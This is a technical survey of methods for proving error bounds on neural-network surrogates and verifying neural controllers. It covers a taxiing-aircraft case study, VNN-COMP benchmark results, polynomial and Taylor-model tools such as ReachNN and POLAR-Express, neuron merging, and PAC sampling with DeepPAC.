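Once the graph is complete, the analysis requires no further calculation with the network. It starts from the unsafe cells and follows the arrows backwards to find the cells from which the aircraft might leave the runway. The remaining cells are safe indefinitely. The table shows their share of the state space.

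| Controller | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 action per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous, with linear models | 84% |
| Continuous, with uncertainty limits widened by 10% | 83% |

The figure is 0% at 100 actions per second because the accumulated excess is too large for the analysis to prove anything; the aircraft may still be safe. With linear models, the analysis follows the controller's response throughout the time step, so the excess does not build up in this way.

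For the second property, the analysis computes which states the aircraft can reach when it starts up to 9 metres from the centre line with its heading off by up to 10 degrees. With continuous control, the set of reachable states shrinks to a small area around the centre. When the controller acts at fixed intervals, the set also shrinks at one action per second but grows uncontrollably at higher frequencies.

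### Queries without an answer

All these results assume that the uncertainty limits are correct in every cell. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove this by running the fidelity queries through two verifiers, α-β-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80% of the cells, neither tool could prove the limits correct or find a counterexample. Most queries timed out in α-β-CROWN even after 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with an error.

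In the other cells, the verifiers proved most of the limits and refuted a few. The counterexamples exceeded the limits by about 5%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore widened every limit by 10% and repeated the closed-loop analysis, and the proved share fell only from 84% to 83%.

This second run suggests that the conclusion can tolerate small mistakes in the limits, but it does not prove this, because the error in the unresolved cells could be larger than in the refuted ones. Limits that are too narrow in one cell could also affect many others, because the graph may lack an arrow that is their only path to the edge of the runway. The 83% result therefore depends on error limits that were proved in at most about one cell in five.

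ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspected that the form of the query caused the difficulty. Verifiers usually check whether an output stays between fixed limits, but here the limits change with the input. The researchers had to modify the network for α-β-CROWN and write special code for nnenum.

### The camera images

Even with a proof for every cell, the guarantee would not cover a real aircraft, because the analysis uses generated pictures. No formula describes all the pictures a camera might take from a given position, so a generative model replaces the camera. This model is a network trained to produce a plausible picture of the taxiway from p, θ and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The network f in the fidelity query is this generator followed by the controller, so its input is four numbers rather than thousands of pixels.

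The guarantee covers every picture that the generator can produce within these ranges, but not pictures with features it never produces, such as a shadow or a patch of snow. To keep the network small, Katz and colleagues reduced the colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale pictures of 8 by 16, and replaced the original convolutional generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. A fidelity query can bound the error of the linear model, but not the errors from these earlier steps.

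Some more recent queries test generators themselves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays within a permitted amount of the requested distance. The best tools in the competition settled 20 of the 21 queries, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples, so in most queries the estimate was off by more than the permitted amount for at least one input in the region.

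Such a proof would rule out a generator that draws the vehicle at the wrong distance. But the judge is a trained network, and the generator could pass its check with pictures that no camera would produce. Only a comparison with real photographs can address this, and a finite set of photographs gives statistical evidence rather than a proof over all pictures.

### LinearizeNN

ArjomandBigdeli and Bak turned the unresolved problem into a benchmark called LinearizeNN. It has 60 fidelity queries about the taxiing network, each for one linear model and its region. The network has about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. Each query asks whether

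A·x + b + U_lb ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U_ub for every x in X

This condition is the same as |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε, except that the lower and upper limits can differ. The competition's older file format could not express it, because both sides contain x. The solution was to build part of the condition into the network. A skip connection carries the inputs past the hidden layers, and an additional linear layer combines them with the network's output. The verifier then only has to compare the result with fixed limits.

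For the surrogate g in the running example, the extended network computes

f − g = 0.25 + 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the limits are −0.25 and 0.25. The terms 0.5·x1 and −0.5·x2 bypass the ReLU through the skip connection. This arrangement also keeps track of the inputs that f and g share.

The next table shows how many of the 60 queries each tool solved in 2026 and in the previous year's competition. The 2025 results come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A dash means the tool did not take part.

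| Tool | Main method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 60 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with computed bounds | 60 | 60 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 60 | 60 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 60 | 60 |
| nnenum | Sets described by linear constraints | 60 | 60 |
| Bright | Linear bounds with branch and bound | – | 60 |
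| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and MILP with branch and bound | – | 60 |
| NNV | Sets described by linear constraints | 41 | 60 |
| n2v | Sets described by linear constraints, zonotopes | – | 54 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without branch and bound | – | 15 |
| Agate | Intervals with branch and bound | – | 0 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation, no proof | 60 | 60 |

Every tool that solved all 60 queries reported that the limits hold in 59 cases and fail in one. The competition rewards an answer within the time limit, regardless of speed. In 2026, the time limits for the 60 queries added up to 15 hours, an average of 15 minutes per query. In the original study, α-β-CROWN had not answered most queries after 12 hours.

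The 60 queries may be easier than the ones that failed in 2024, so the progress may be smaller than it looks. The benchmark's description does not cover how ArjomandBigdeli and Bak chose them from the 16,384 cells. If the other cells were no harder than these 60, checking them all would take at most about 4,100 hours (170 days) on one machine, and the work is easy to divide among many machines. Nobody appears to have done this for the full taxiing system.

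Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds once, with adjusted slopes but no splitting. It proved 14 of the 59 valid limits. The other 45 were also true, but the bounds were too loose to prove them without splitting the problem into cases. Splitting suits a network with four inputs, because halving every side of the region produces only 16 smaller boxes, compared with 2^216 for the 216 inputs of the Airbus network.

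### How far to trust the answers

SobolBox matched the best tools on LinearizeNN without proving anything. It runs the network on many points, searches for extreme outputs starting from the most promising ones, and reports the limits as valid if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The method did much worse on other benchmarks in 2025. The organisers counted 55 incorrect results under strict rules and 437 when they allowed a small rounding tolerance. Sampling can therefore suggest a good ε on some networks, but its success on those networks does not justify skipping the proof on others.

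NNV and n2v also include a statistical method with probabilistic guarantees, so some of their answers may not be proofs either. Seven other tools solved all 60 queries in 2026 and agreed on every answer. Agreement between independent programs is good evidence that the answers are correct, but each program could contain errors. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

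Rounding errors are another source of doubt. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for them when it runs on an ordinary processor. It ran on one in 2025 and still proved all 59 valid limits, which makes this the strictest of the results.

Counterexamples are sensitive to rounding too. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so in 2026 the organisers reran every submitted counterexample in a fixed environment. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, they did not penalise the tool, but they did not use the counterexample to overrule another tool's proof. Fidelity queries can easily run into such borderline cases because step 4 of the loop sets ε to an error that actually occurs. Adding a small margin to ε before the first query avoids the problem.

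### VNN-LIB 2.0

The competition states its properties in the VNN-LIB format. Version 1.0 was a small subset of the standard language for SMT solvers. It had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in what they accepted. Version 1.0 also could not express linear constraints that combine several variables, or properties that involve two networks or the same network twice.

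Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, removes these restrictions. It has a formal grammar, allows nonlinear operations and comes with ready-made readers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. For surrogates, this makes three kinds of query easier to write:

- The limits on f(x) can depend on x, so the condition in LinearizeNN no longer needs a skip connection.
- If the surrogate is itself a small network, the file can declare both networks and compare their outputs on the same input.
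- A monotonicity query can apply f to two different inputs, as the method with two copies of the network requires.

Being able to write a query does not make it easier to solve, because a verifier still has to track how the two models depend on the same inputs. PyRAT's developers report using a form of zonotope for this. In 2026, all benchmarks in the main part of the competition, including LinearizeNN, came in both the old version and version 2.0. Most tools could read most of the version 2.0 files and used the old version when a file contained something unsupported. Ladner and colleagues plan to use only version 2.0 from next year.

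### SMT and bound propagation on the same query

No general-purpose SMT solver took part in the competition, so its results do not show how one would perform on these queries. Research on physical systems offers a better comparison. There, a neural network approximates a known formula, whereas here a linear model approximates the network, but the query has the same form.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe used an SMT solver for this in *Neural Abstractions* (2022). They trained a small ReLU network to imitate the equations of a physical system and asked the solver for a state where the error exceeded a chosen bound. They added any such state to the training data and repeated the process until the solver found none. The network with its error bound then replaced the original equations in a safety analysis, just as the linear models did for the aircraft. Because a ReLU network is affine within each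 cell, tools for piecewise linear systems could complete the analysis. The method also worked for equations whose slopes become infinite at some points, which many other tools cannot handle. The test systems had at most three variables.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) replaces the SMT solver with linear bounds. It encloses the formula and the network between affine functions on a small box, then bounds their difference. It splits boxes where the bound is too loose and can process many boxes in parallel.

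A small example shows how the two approaches differ. Let the known function be x² on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the network be

n(x) = 0.5·x + ReLU(x − 0.5)

The network's output equals x² at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 and is too high in between. The largest error is 0.0625, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75.

To prove an error bound of 0.07, an SMT solver checks the two cases of the ReLU. If x is at most 0.5, an error above 0.07 requires 0.5·x − x² > 0.07, which has no solution because the left side never exceeds 0.0625. The other case is similar. The solver must also rule out n(x) falling more than 0.07 below x², which cannot happen because n(x) is never below x². Each case requires solving a quadratic inequality. With sines or exponentials in place of x², the proof would need a δ-complete solver.

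Linear bound propagation avoids nonlinear inequalities. On the whole interval, x² and the network both lie between the line x and the line x − 0.25, which is tangent to x². This only proves an error bound of 0.25. Splitting the interval at 0.5 fixes the ReLU in each half. On the left half, the network is exactly 0.5·x and x² lies between 0.5·x − 0.0625 and 0.5·x, so the error is at most 0.0625. The right half gives the same result, so one split is enough to obtain the exact error bound.

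Proving a smaller gap requires more splitting. For x², the gap between the two lines on an interval of width w is w²/4, so halving the interval reduces the gap by a factor of four. Reducing it to 0.0001 takes 50 intervals. Splitting each variable this finely takes 50³ = 125,000 boxes for three variables and more than 15 billion for six. Each box needs only a short, independent calculation, so a graphics processor can handle thousands at once. An SMT solver does not need a fixed grid of boxes, but nonlinear formulas become difficult for it even with few variables, and its search is harder to divide among processors.

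A local affine surrogate is simpler to verify against than x² because linear bounds represent A·x + b exactly, so the whole gap comes from the network's ReLUs. *Certified Neural Approximations* also covers replacing a larger network with a compressed one. Both networks then contribute to the gap, and the verifier may have to split on the ReLUs of either.

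## Polynomials and reduced networks built with an error bound

Bounding the error of a fitted linear model requires a separate query, which the verifier may fail to resolve. Linear bound propagation instead produces an affine surrogate and its error bound together. Similar methods exist for polynomials, which can approximate a nonlinear network more closely, and for smaller networks that keep part of the original.

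### Bernstein polynomials

A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of the network's outputs on a grid. For a single input between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(d−k)

The sum runs from k = 0 to d, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Grid points near x get most of the weight. With several inputs, the weight of a grid point is the product of one such weight per input. Rescaling the inputs extends the formula to any box.

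For the running example f = x2 + min(x1, x2) on the unit square, degree 1 in each input uses only the four corners. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and 2 at (1, 1), which gives

B(x1, x2) = x2 + x1·x2

The difference f − B is 0 on all four edges and rises to 0.25 at the centre of the square. Adding 0.125 to B therefore gives a surrogate with an error bound of 0.125, half that of the best affine function.

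The Bernstein form also helps with statement (A), the proof about the surrogate alone. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses the fact that a polynomial in this form stays between its smallest and largest coefficients. The coefficients of B are the four sampled outputs, so B lies between 0 and 2. Interval analysis gave x − x² a range of [−1, 1] on [0, 1]. Its Bernstein coefficients there are 0, 0.5 and 0, so its range lies within [0, 0.5]. Halving the interval once gives coefficients of 0, 0.25 and 0.25 on the left and the same numbers in reverse on the right, and these give the exact range, [0, 0.25].

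### An error bound from the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is its largest rate of change: moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, use it to bound the error of a Bernstein polynomial with degrees d1 to dm in the m inputs:

ε = (L/2) · √(1/d1 + … + 1/dm) · w

Here w is the length of the box's longest side. On a unit box, the grid points that contribute to B(x) have a root-mean-square distance from x of at most ½·√(1/d1 + … + 1/dm). The average of f at these points differs from f(x) by at most L times this distance.

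Multiplying the largest stretching factors of the layers gives an upper limit on L. For a ReLU layer, this factor is the norm of its weight matrix. In the running example, each of the two layers stretches distances by at most √2, so the limit is 2, which is the exact value of L. In deeper networks the product is often far too large. Huang and colleagues reduce it by computing the range of every neuron's input. They then leave out ReLUs that stay inactive and use a smaller slope for sigmoids whose input stays away from zero.

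Even with the exact L, the formula overestimates the error. It gives 1.41 for degree 1, where the true largest error is 0.25, and 0.82 for degree 3, where the true largest error is 0.16. To guarantee an error of at most 0.25 in advance, the formula requires degree 32 in each input, or 1,089 coefficients.

The number of coefficients also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree 3 in each input has 4² = 16 coefficients for two inputs and 4^10 = 1,048,576 for ten, and computing each coefficient takes one run of the network.

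### Tightening the bound with a grid

ReachNN computes a tighter bound after it has built the polynomial B. It divides the box into small cells, finds the largest difference between B and the network f at the cell centres, and adds L·D, where D is the diagonal of a cell. Every point is within D/2 of the centre of its cell, and over that distance f and B should each change by at most L·D/2, so their difference should grow by at most L·D. The resulting bound covers every point in the box, whereas random samples only suggest a bound.

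However, the proof by Huang and colleagues wrongly assumes that B never changes faster than f. This holds when one input changes at a time, but not in every direction. In the running example, f has a Lipschitz constant of 2, while B has a slope of √5 ≈ 2.24 at the corner (1, 1). Multiplying L·D by (1 + √m)/2 fixes the proof and increases that term by 21% for two inputs and 50% for four.

The number of network runs is the larger problem. In the running example, reducing L·D to 0.01 takes 283 cells per side, or 80,089 runs. The error bound is then 0.26 with or without the correction. With ten inputs and the same L, the same precision would take about 10^28 runs.

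Huang and colleagues tested ReachNN on 24 small controllers for systems with two to four variables, and proved that 16 of them steer the system into its target. The runs took from about two minutes to nine hours. The grid accounts for most of this time and, in some cases, most of the error bound. For one ReLU controller, the polynomial and the network differed by only about 10^−12 at the sampled points of a small box, yet the error bound was 0.009. The network is probably affine on that box. Linear bound propagation can detect this from the weights, but ReachNN uses the weights only to compute L.

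The method can fail when a network has a large L. For a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, the computed limit on L was 874.5, and the analysis became useless at the tenth of 25 steps. Huang and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the controller while keeping L small. This lowered the limit to 14.7 and made the analysis much tighter. But the result covers only the new network, which would have to replace the original controller.

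### Why control systems need more than an output range

ReachNN was designed for control systems such as the taxiing aircraft, where any overestimate of the reachable states carries over to the next step.

Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −0.5·x, and the next state is x + u, so the state halves at every step. If the analysis keeps only the range of u, which is [−0.5, 0.5], it has to add the ranges of x and u, which gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. After ten steps the computed range is ±58. If the analysis instead keeps u as a function of x with an error bound of 0.01, the terms in x partly cancel, and the computed range shrinks to ±0.51 after one step and ±0.021 after ten.

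Huang and colleagues saw the same effect in a controller that combines ReLU and tanh activations. When they used only output ranges, the analysis had to stop after 25 steps because the computed sets had grown too large. Using polynomials, they proved that the system reaches its target at step 35.

### Taylor models through one layer

A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an interval I, called the remainder, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the region. The polynomial is the surrogate, and the remainder bounds its error. Despite the name, p does not have to be a Taylor expansion, which would need derivatives that a ReLU lacks at zero.

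Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, pass Taylor models through a network one layer at a time. In the running example, the steps are:

1. The weighted sums are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Both are already polynomials, so their remainders are zero. Their ranges are [0, 2] and [−1, 1].
2. The first ReLU is always active and leaves its input unchanged.
3. The second ReLU can switch. Its Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 on [−1, 1] is (t + 1)²/4, where t is the ReLU's input. This curve never lies below the ReLU, and the gap is largest at t = 0, where it is 0.25.
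4. Moving the curve down by half the gap gives (t + 1)²/4 − 0.125, with a remainder of [−0.125, 0.125].
5. Substituting t = x1 − x2 and subtracting from the first ReLU's output gives the Taylor model of f:

x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2 + 1)²/4 + 0.125 + [−0.125, 0.125]

It proves that f is at least −0.25 on the square, whereas linear bounds give only −0.5. With degree 1 in step 3, the same procedure returns the affine surrogate g and its error bound of 0.25. Degree 4 reduces the error bound to 0.094. At high degrees, halving the remainder requires about quadrupling the degree.

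Working layer by layer avoids the grid over all inputs, because each activation function has only one variable. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, POLAR-Express still bounds the error of a Bernstein polynomial by sampling, but along a single line, where the assumption about rates of change is correct. The final polynomial can also be much shorter, since the program can limit its total degree and move higher-degree terms into the remainder.

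In deeper networks, each layer receives a polynomial and a remainder from the previous layer, and the remainder tends to grow. One way POLAR-Express limits this growth is by trying both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for smooth activation functions and keeping the one that gives the smaller remainder after substitution. This is not always the one that fits the activation function best.

POLAR-Express also delays turning remainders into intervals. Suppose two errors a and b, each between −1 and 1, pass through a layer that outputs a + b and a − b, and then through a second identical layer. The final values are 2a and 2b, which lie within ±2. Computing an interval after each layer gives ±2 and then ±4. POLAR-Express multiplies the linear parts of the layers together and computes the interval at the end, which gives ±2. This makes its running time grow with the square of the number of layers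 instead of in proportion to it.

### POLAR-Express compared with other tools

Sherlock, an earlier tool, fits polynomials to pieces of a ReLU network and bounds their error, but it cannot handle other activation functions. The next table gives the times in seconds for the six ReLU controllers that all three tools verified.

| System | Variables | Sherlock | ReachNN | POLAR-Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
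| 1 | 2 | 41 | 3,184 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 128 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 139 | 982 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3 | 19 | 396 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 5,487 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 33 | 7,842 | 0.1 |

The times for Sherlock and ReachNN come from Huang and colleagues, and those for POLAR-Express come from Wang and colleagues, who used a different computer and slightly different targets for systems 4 and 5. Neither difference could explain a speedup of several hundred times or more. Part of the speedup comes from the special treatment of ReLUs in steps 3 and 4. On system 5, this treatment reduced the time from 7.1 seconds in a previous version to 1.8 seconds and gave tighter sets.

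Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six newer tools on 29 controllers, including those for the six systems above. POLAR-Express settled all 29, with 25 proofs and four refutations. The table shows results for the four largest systems and some of the tools.

| System | Network inputs | POLAR-Express | CORA | JuliaReach | Verisig 2.0 | α-β-CROWN with Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
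| Cruise control | 6 | 3 s | 4 s | no proof | 1,980 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 46 s | 34 s | 37 s | no proof | no proof |
| Attitude control | 6 | 9 s | 2 s | 20 s | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 529 s | unsound | no proof | no proof | no proof |

POLAR-Express was not always the fastest tool, but it was the only one that produced a valid proof for the quadrotor. CORA's result for the quadrotor was wrong, because simulated flights left the sets it had computed. Wang and colleagues compared tightness only in plots. On small systems, the sets from POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 almost coincide. On larger ones, the sets from Verisig 2.0 are much wider or cover fewer steps. Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express and chose the settings for the other tools.

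The last column supports the argument for tracking dependence. α-β-CROWN solved every query in the LinearizeNN benchmark, but here it only supplied output ranges to Flow*, a program that analyses differential equations, and the combination left 27 of the 29 controllers undecided. CORA did much better with a kind of zonotope that allows products of noise variables. It also records how values depend on one another, though not as functions of the starting state.

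These proofs cover a fixed number of steps from a small set of starting states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that pass sets of states through the machine and the network in turn handle more variables but lose precision. Encoding both as a single problem for a solver is more precise but takes much more computation.

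One can analyse larger networks by giving up the proof that links the surrogate to the original. Albool and Shoukry analyse networks that use Bernstein polynomials as activation functions. One imitates part of TinyBERT, a small language model, and another represents a simulated running robot together with its controller. The bounds they compute are certified for these surrogates, but they only tested how well the surrogates match the originals.

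### Merging neurons

A reduced network is a surrogate made by removing neurons from the original. Ladner and Althoff introduced a merging rule for this in 2023, which Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, restate as follows:

1. Use interval analysis to compute the range of every neuron's output over the region.
2. Choose a group of neurons with similar ranges in one layer and remove them.
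3. Multiply the range of each removed neuron by its weight in the next layer and add the results to the constant there. The constant becomes an interval.

Elboher and colleagues give an example with five hidden neurons and one output. On the chosen region, two of the neurons always output 0 and a third lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights in the output are 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute

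1·[0, 0] + 1·[0, 0] − 5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45]

This interval replaces all three neurons. For any input in the region, the reduced network now gives an interval of width 0.1 that contains the original output. The middle of the interval serves as the surrogate, with an error bound of 0.05. The two remaining neurons lie in [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2] and have weights −5 and 1, so the output lies in [−0.25, 0.65]. (Elboher and colleagues print [−0.05, 0.45], which is an addition error.)

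The rule is sound for any group of neurons, but it works best for neurons whose outputs hardly vary, such as inactive ReLUs or saturated sigmoids. In the running example, the second ReLU's output varies from 0 to 1 and has weight −1, so removing it gives the reduced network x1 + x2 + [−1, 0], with an error bound of 0.5. A pair of linear bounds on the same ReLU gives an error bound of 0.25, because the linear bounds still depend on the inputs.

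A solver needs little change to handle the interval. The equation for a neuron in the next layer becomes two inequalities, one with the lower end of the interval as the constant and one with the upper end. Alternatively, the interval becomes an extra input with its own limits. To check the proof that the reduced network encloses the original, a separate program would only have to repeat the interval calculations. Elboher and colleagues propose such a check but have not yet measured the computing resources it needs.

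### Undoing merges

If the reduced network has the property, so does the original. If the solver returns a spurious counterexample, the intervals are too wide, so the program restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. If it restores all of them, it is checking the original network, so it reaches the same result as a direct proof, but the earlier attempts were wasted.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a classifier that has three hidden neurons. The first two output values between 1 and 5, and the third between 5 and 7. In the score for class 1, their weights are 2, 1 and 1. In the score for class 2, the first two weights add up to 2, the third is 5 and the constant is 10. The aim is to prove that the classifier always predicts class 2.

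| Merged neurons | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with range [1, 7] | 4·[1, 7] = [4, 28] | 10 + 7·[1, 7] = [17, 59] | no |
| First two, with range [1, 5] | 3·[1, 5] + [5, 7] = [8, 22] | 10 + 2·[1, 5] + 5·[5, 7] = [37, 55] | yes |

In the first row, class 1 could reach 28 only if all three neurons output 7, but the first two never exceed 5. Separating the third neuron removes this impossible case.

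As a shortcut, the example gives the merged neurons one range and adds up their weights. This is safe here because all the weights are positive. With weights of 1 and −1, the sum would be 0, even though the two neurons may have different outputs and so make a nonzero contribution. The rule above avoids this mistake by multiplying each neuron's range by its own weight.

### Reduced networks for explanations

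Bassan and colleagues use reduced networks to speed up the search for sufficient sets of features. The standard method runs every query on the full network, while theirs starts each query on a reduced network and restores neurons only after a spurious counterexample. Later queries tend to be harder because more features vary, so the method starts them at the network size that last succeeded. The final set of features is the same as with the full network.

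The table shows the average time to finish and the average number of features left in the explanation if the run stops at a time limit. The limits were 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for photographs and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Time, full network | Time, reduced networks | Features at limit, full network | Features at limit, reduced networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
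| Photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The savings of 41%, 36% and 56% are useful, but small compared with the gains from moving from ReachNN to POLAR-Express. The program must build a new reduced network for every query, because freeing another feature widens the ranges of the neurons. For some features, it also needs nearly the whole network to decide whether they belong in the explanation.

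Changing the network's size during the run helps more for digits than for photographs. For digits, 204 features remain when the size can change. A network fixed at 10% of its neurons left 507 at the time limit, because its intervals were too wide to free many. A network fixed at 50% left 286, and one fixed at 90% left 373 because the queries took longer. For photographs, a network fixed at 90% left 311 features, almost the same as the 308 in the table.

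Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchor on the same kind of bounded region. Its explanations were sufficient for 25% of digits, 3% of photographs and 17% of traffic signs. Anchor's explanations therefore often fail even when the other features can change only a little. The earlier test on boosted trees let those features take any value.

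## Error bounds estimated from samples

A verifier needs the network's weights to prove an error bound, and on large networks it may never finish. Sampling needs only the network's outputs, but it supports a weaker statement called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. For a surrogate g with error bound ε, it reads:

with confidence 1 − β, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all but a fraction α of the region

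The fraction α is the maximum probability that a newly sampled point violates the error bound. The number β is the probability of drawing a set of samples that leads to a false statement.

### Sampling instead of a fidelity query

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepPAC, a tool that checks in this way whether a classifier's label can change within a box. For an input with label c, it works with the score differences Δ_j = f_j − f_c, which must stay negative for every other label j for the label to stay the same.

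1. Draw K points uniformly at random from the box and run the network on each.
2. Fit an affine function g_j to each Δ_j with a linear program, which minimises ε subject to |g_j(x) − Δ_j(x)| ≤ ε for every sampled x and every j.
3. Compute the maximum of each g_j over the box, which lies at a corner.
4. If every maximum plus ε is negative, certify the label. Otherwise run the network at those corners, since they are promising candidates for a counterexample.

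The fit-and-check loop also used a linear program of this kind, but there a verifier had to confirm ε. DeepPAC relies on a minimum number of samples instead:

K ≥ (2/α)·(ln(1/β) + number of unknowns)

The unknowns are the coefficients of the affine functions and ε. Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small network that has two inputs and two labels. It has one score difference, so the four unknowns are two weights, a constant and ε. For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the rule gives 200·(6.91 + 4), or 2,182 samples. The linear program returns g = −22.41 + 2.80·x1 − 9.10·x2 with ε = 9.82. On the box from −1 to 1, g is largest at (1, −1), where it is −10.51. Adding ε gives −0.69, so DeepPAC certifies the label.

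*TrajPAC* (2023) extends the method to networks that predict where pedestrians will walk. It keeps the affine form because a continuous function is nearly affine on a small enough region.

### Why the number of unknowns matters

The rule comes from scenario optimisation, a control engineering technique that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. In a linear program with four unknowns, at most four samples normally determine the solution, and removing any of the others does not change it. A new sample can violate the error bound only if it is one of the few that determine the solution for all K + 1 samples. Since the samples are interchangeable, the chance of that is at most 4/(K + 1), or about 0.2% for K = 2,182.

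That figure is an average over many runs. The rule requires more samples because the fraction of exceptions has to stay below α in all but a share β of runs. It is also a simplified formula. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, use a sharper condition, which for n unknowns and no discarded samples is

Σ C(K, i)·α^i·(1 − α)^(K−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to n − 1

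For the two-input example, about 1,300 samples satisfy it.

High confidence requires relatively few extra samples. The taxiing aircraft example had 16,384 cells, each with a linear model of two state variables and so four unknowns. Dividing β by 16,384 gives 99.9% confidence in all the cells together and raises the requirement from 2,182 to 4,123 samples per cell. Reducing α has a larger effect, since cutting the allowed exceptions by a factor of ten multiplies the number of samples by ten.

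The number of unknowns is the main obstacle for images. A classifier of handwritten digits takes 784 pixels as input and has ten labels, so DeepPAC has to fit nine affine functions with 785 coefficients each. Li and colleagues tried α = 0.4 and β = 0.001, for which the rule requires 35,365 samples. The resulting linear program had more than 630,000 constraints and ran out of memory at 10 GB. Even a solution would have been of little use, because the error could still have exceeded ε on up to 40% of the region. Lowering α to 0.01 would require 1.4 million samples.

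### Shortcuts for large images

DeepPAC reduces the number of unknowns in three ways.

DeepPAC fits each g_j separately with a small linear program, then fixes all the coefficients and draws fresh samples to find a common ε. Because ε is the only unknown in this last step, 1,582 samples are enough for α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. With a thousand labels, DeepPAC can instead fit a single function to the gap between the score of label c and the highest score among the other labels. This is faster but less accurate, because the slope of that gap changes abruptly wherever a different label becomes the highest-scoring of the others.

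**Focusing on important pixels.** DeepPAC first makes a rough fit to find the largest coefficients, then refits those on new samples while keeping the others fixed. With 8,000 new samples, it can refit up to 32 coefficients at the same α and β. A poor first fit makes ε larger but does not invalidate the guarantee, which depends only on the new samples.

ImageNet photographs have about 150,000 input values, so the sample-size rule would require about 30 million samples per score difference. To need fewer samples, DeepPAC divides the photograph into squares of 7 by 7 pixels and gives each square one coefficient per colour. It then takes the most important quarter of the squares, splits each into four and fits the coefficients again, for six rounds of 20,000 samples.

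With these shortcuts, Li and colleagues analysed two ImageNet networks with about 25.6 million parameters each on an ordinary desktop computer. Pixels could change by up to 4/255. In a test with ten labels, DeepPAC certified 30 of 50 images for the first network and 29 for the second, taking about 29 minutes per image. With all 1,000 labels and the single gap function, it certified 10 of 50 images for the first network and 6 for the second, taking about 13 minutes per image.

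The method also works on networks whose weights are secret. Li and colleagues applied it to a commercial image recognition service, using a picture of a dandelion. DeepPAC could not certify the label, but the corner it had computed was a real counterexample, which the service labelled "sky".

### Comparison with proofs, pass rates and attacks

Li and colleagues compared DeepPAC with three other tools on 12 networks that recognise digits. For each image, they looked for the largest change per pixel at which each tool still accepted the label as safe.

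ERAN uses abstract interpretation, so its answer is a proven lower limit on the true value. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an attack that follows the network's gradients towards a wrong label. If the attack succeeds at some level of change, the true value is below that level. PROVERO is a statistical tool that tests whether at least 99% of random samples keep the label. It uses only this pass rate and doesn't fit a model of the network.

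DeepPAC's estimates mostly fell between those of ERAN and PGD. PROVERO's were far larger, usually over 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, even though PGD found counterexamples at much smaller changes. On three networks for small colour photographs, ERAN proved almost nothing for changes of 4/255 or more. PROVERO again accepted more images than withstood the PGD attack, while DeepPAC's results stayed between those of ERAN and PGD.

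A counterexample from PGD does not make PROVERO's answer false. The answer means that at most 1% of random changes alter the label, and the counterexample can lie within that 1%. The comparison therefore shows that a high pass rate is a poor guide to how easily an attack succeeds.

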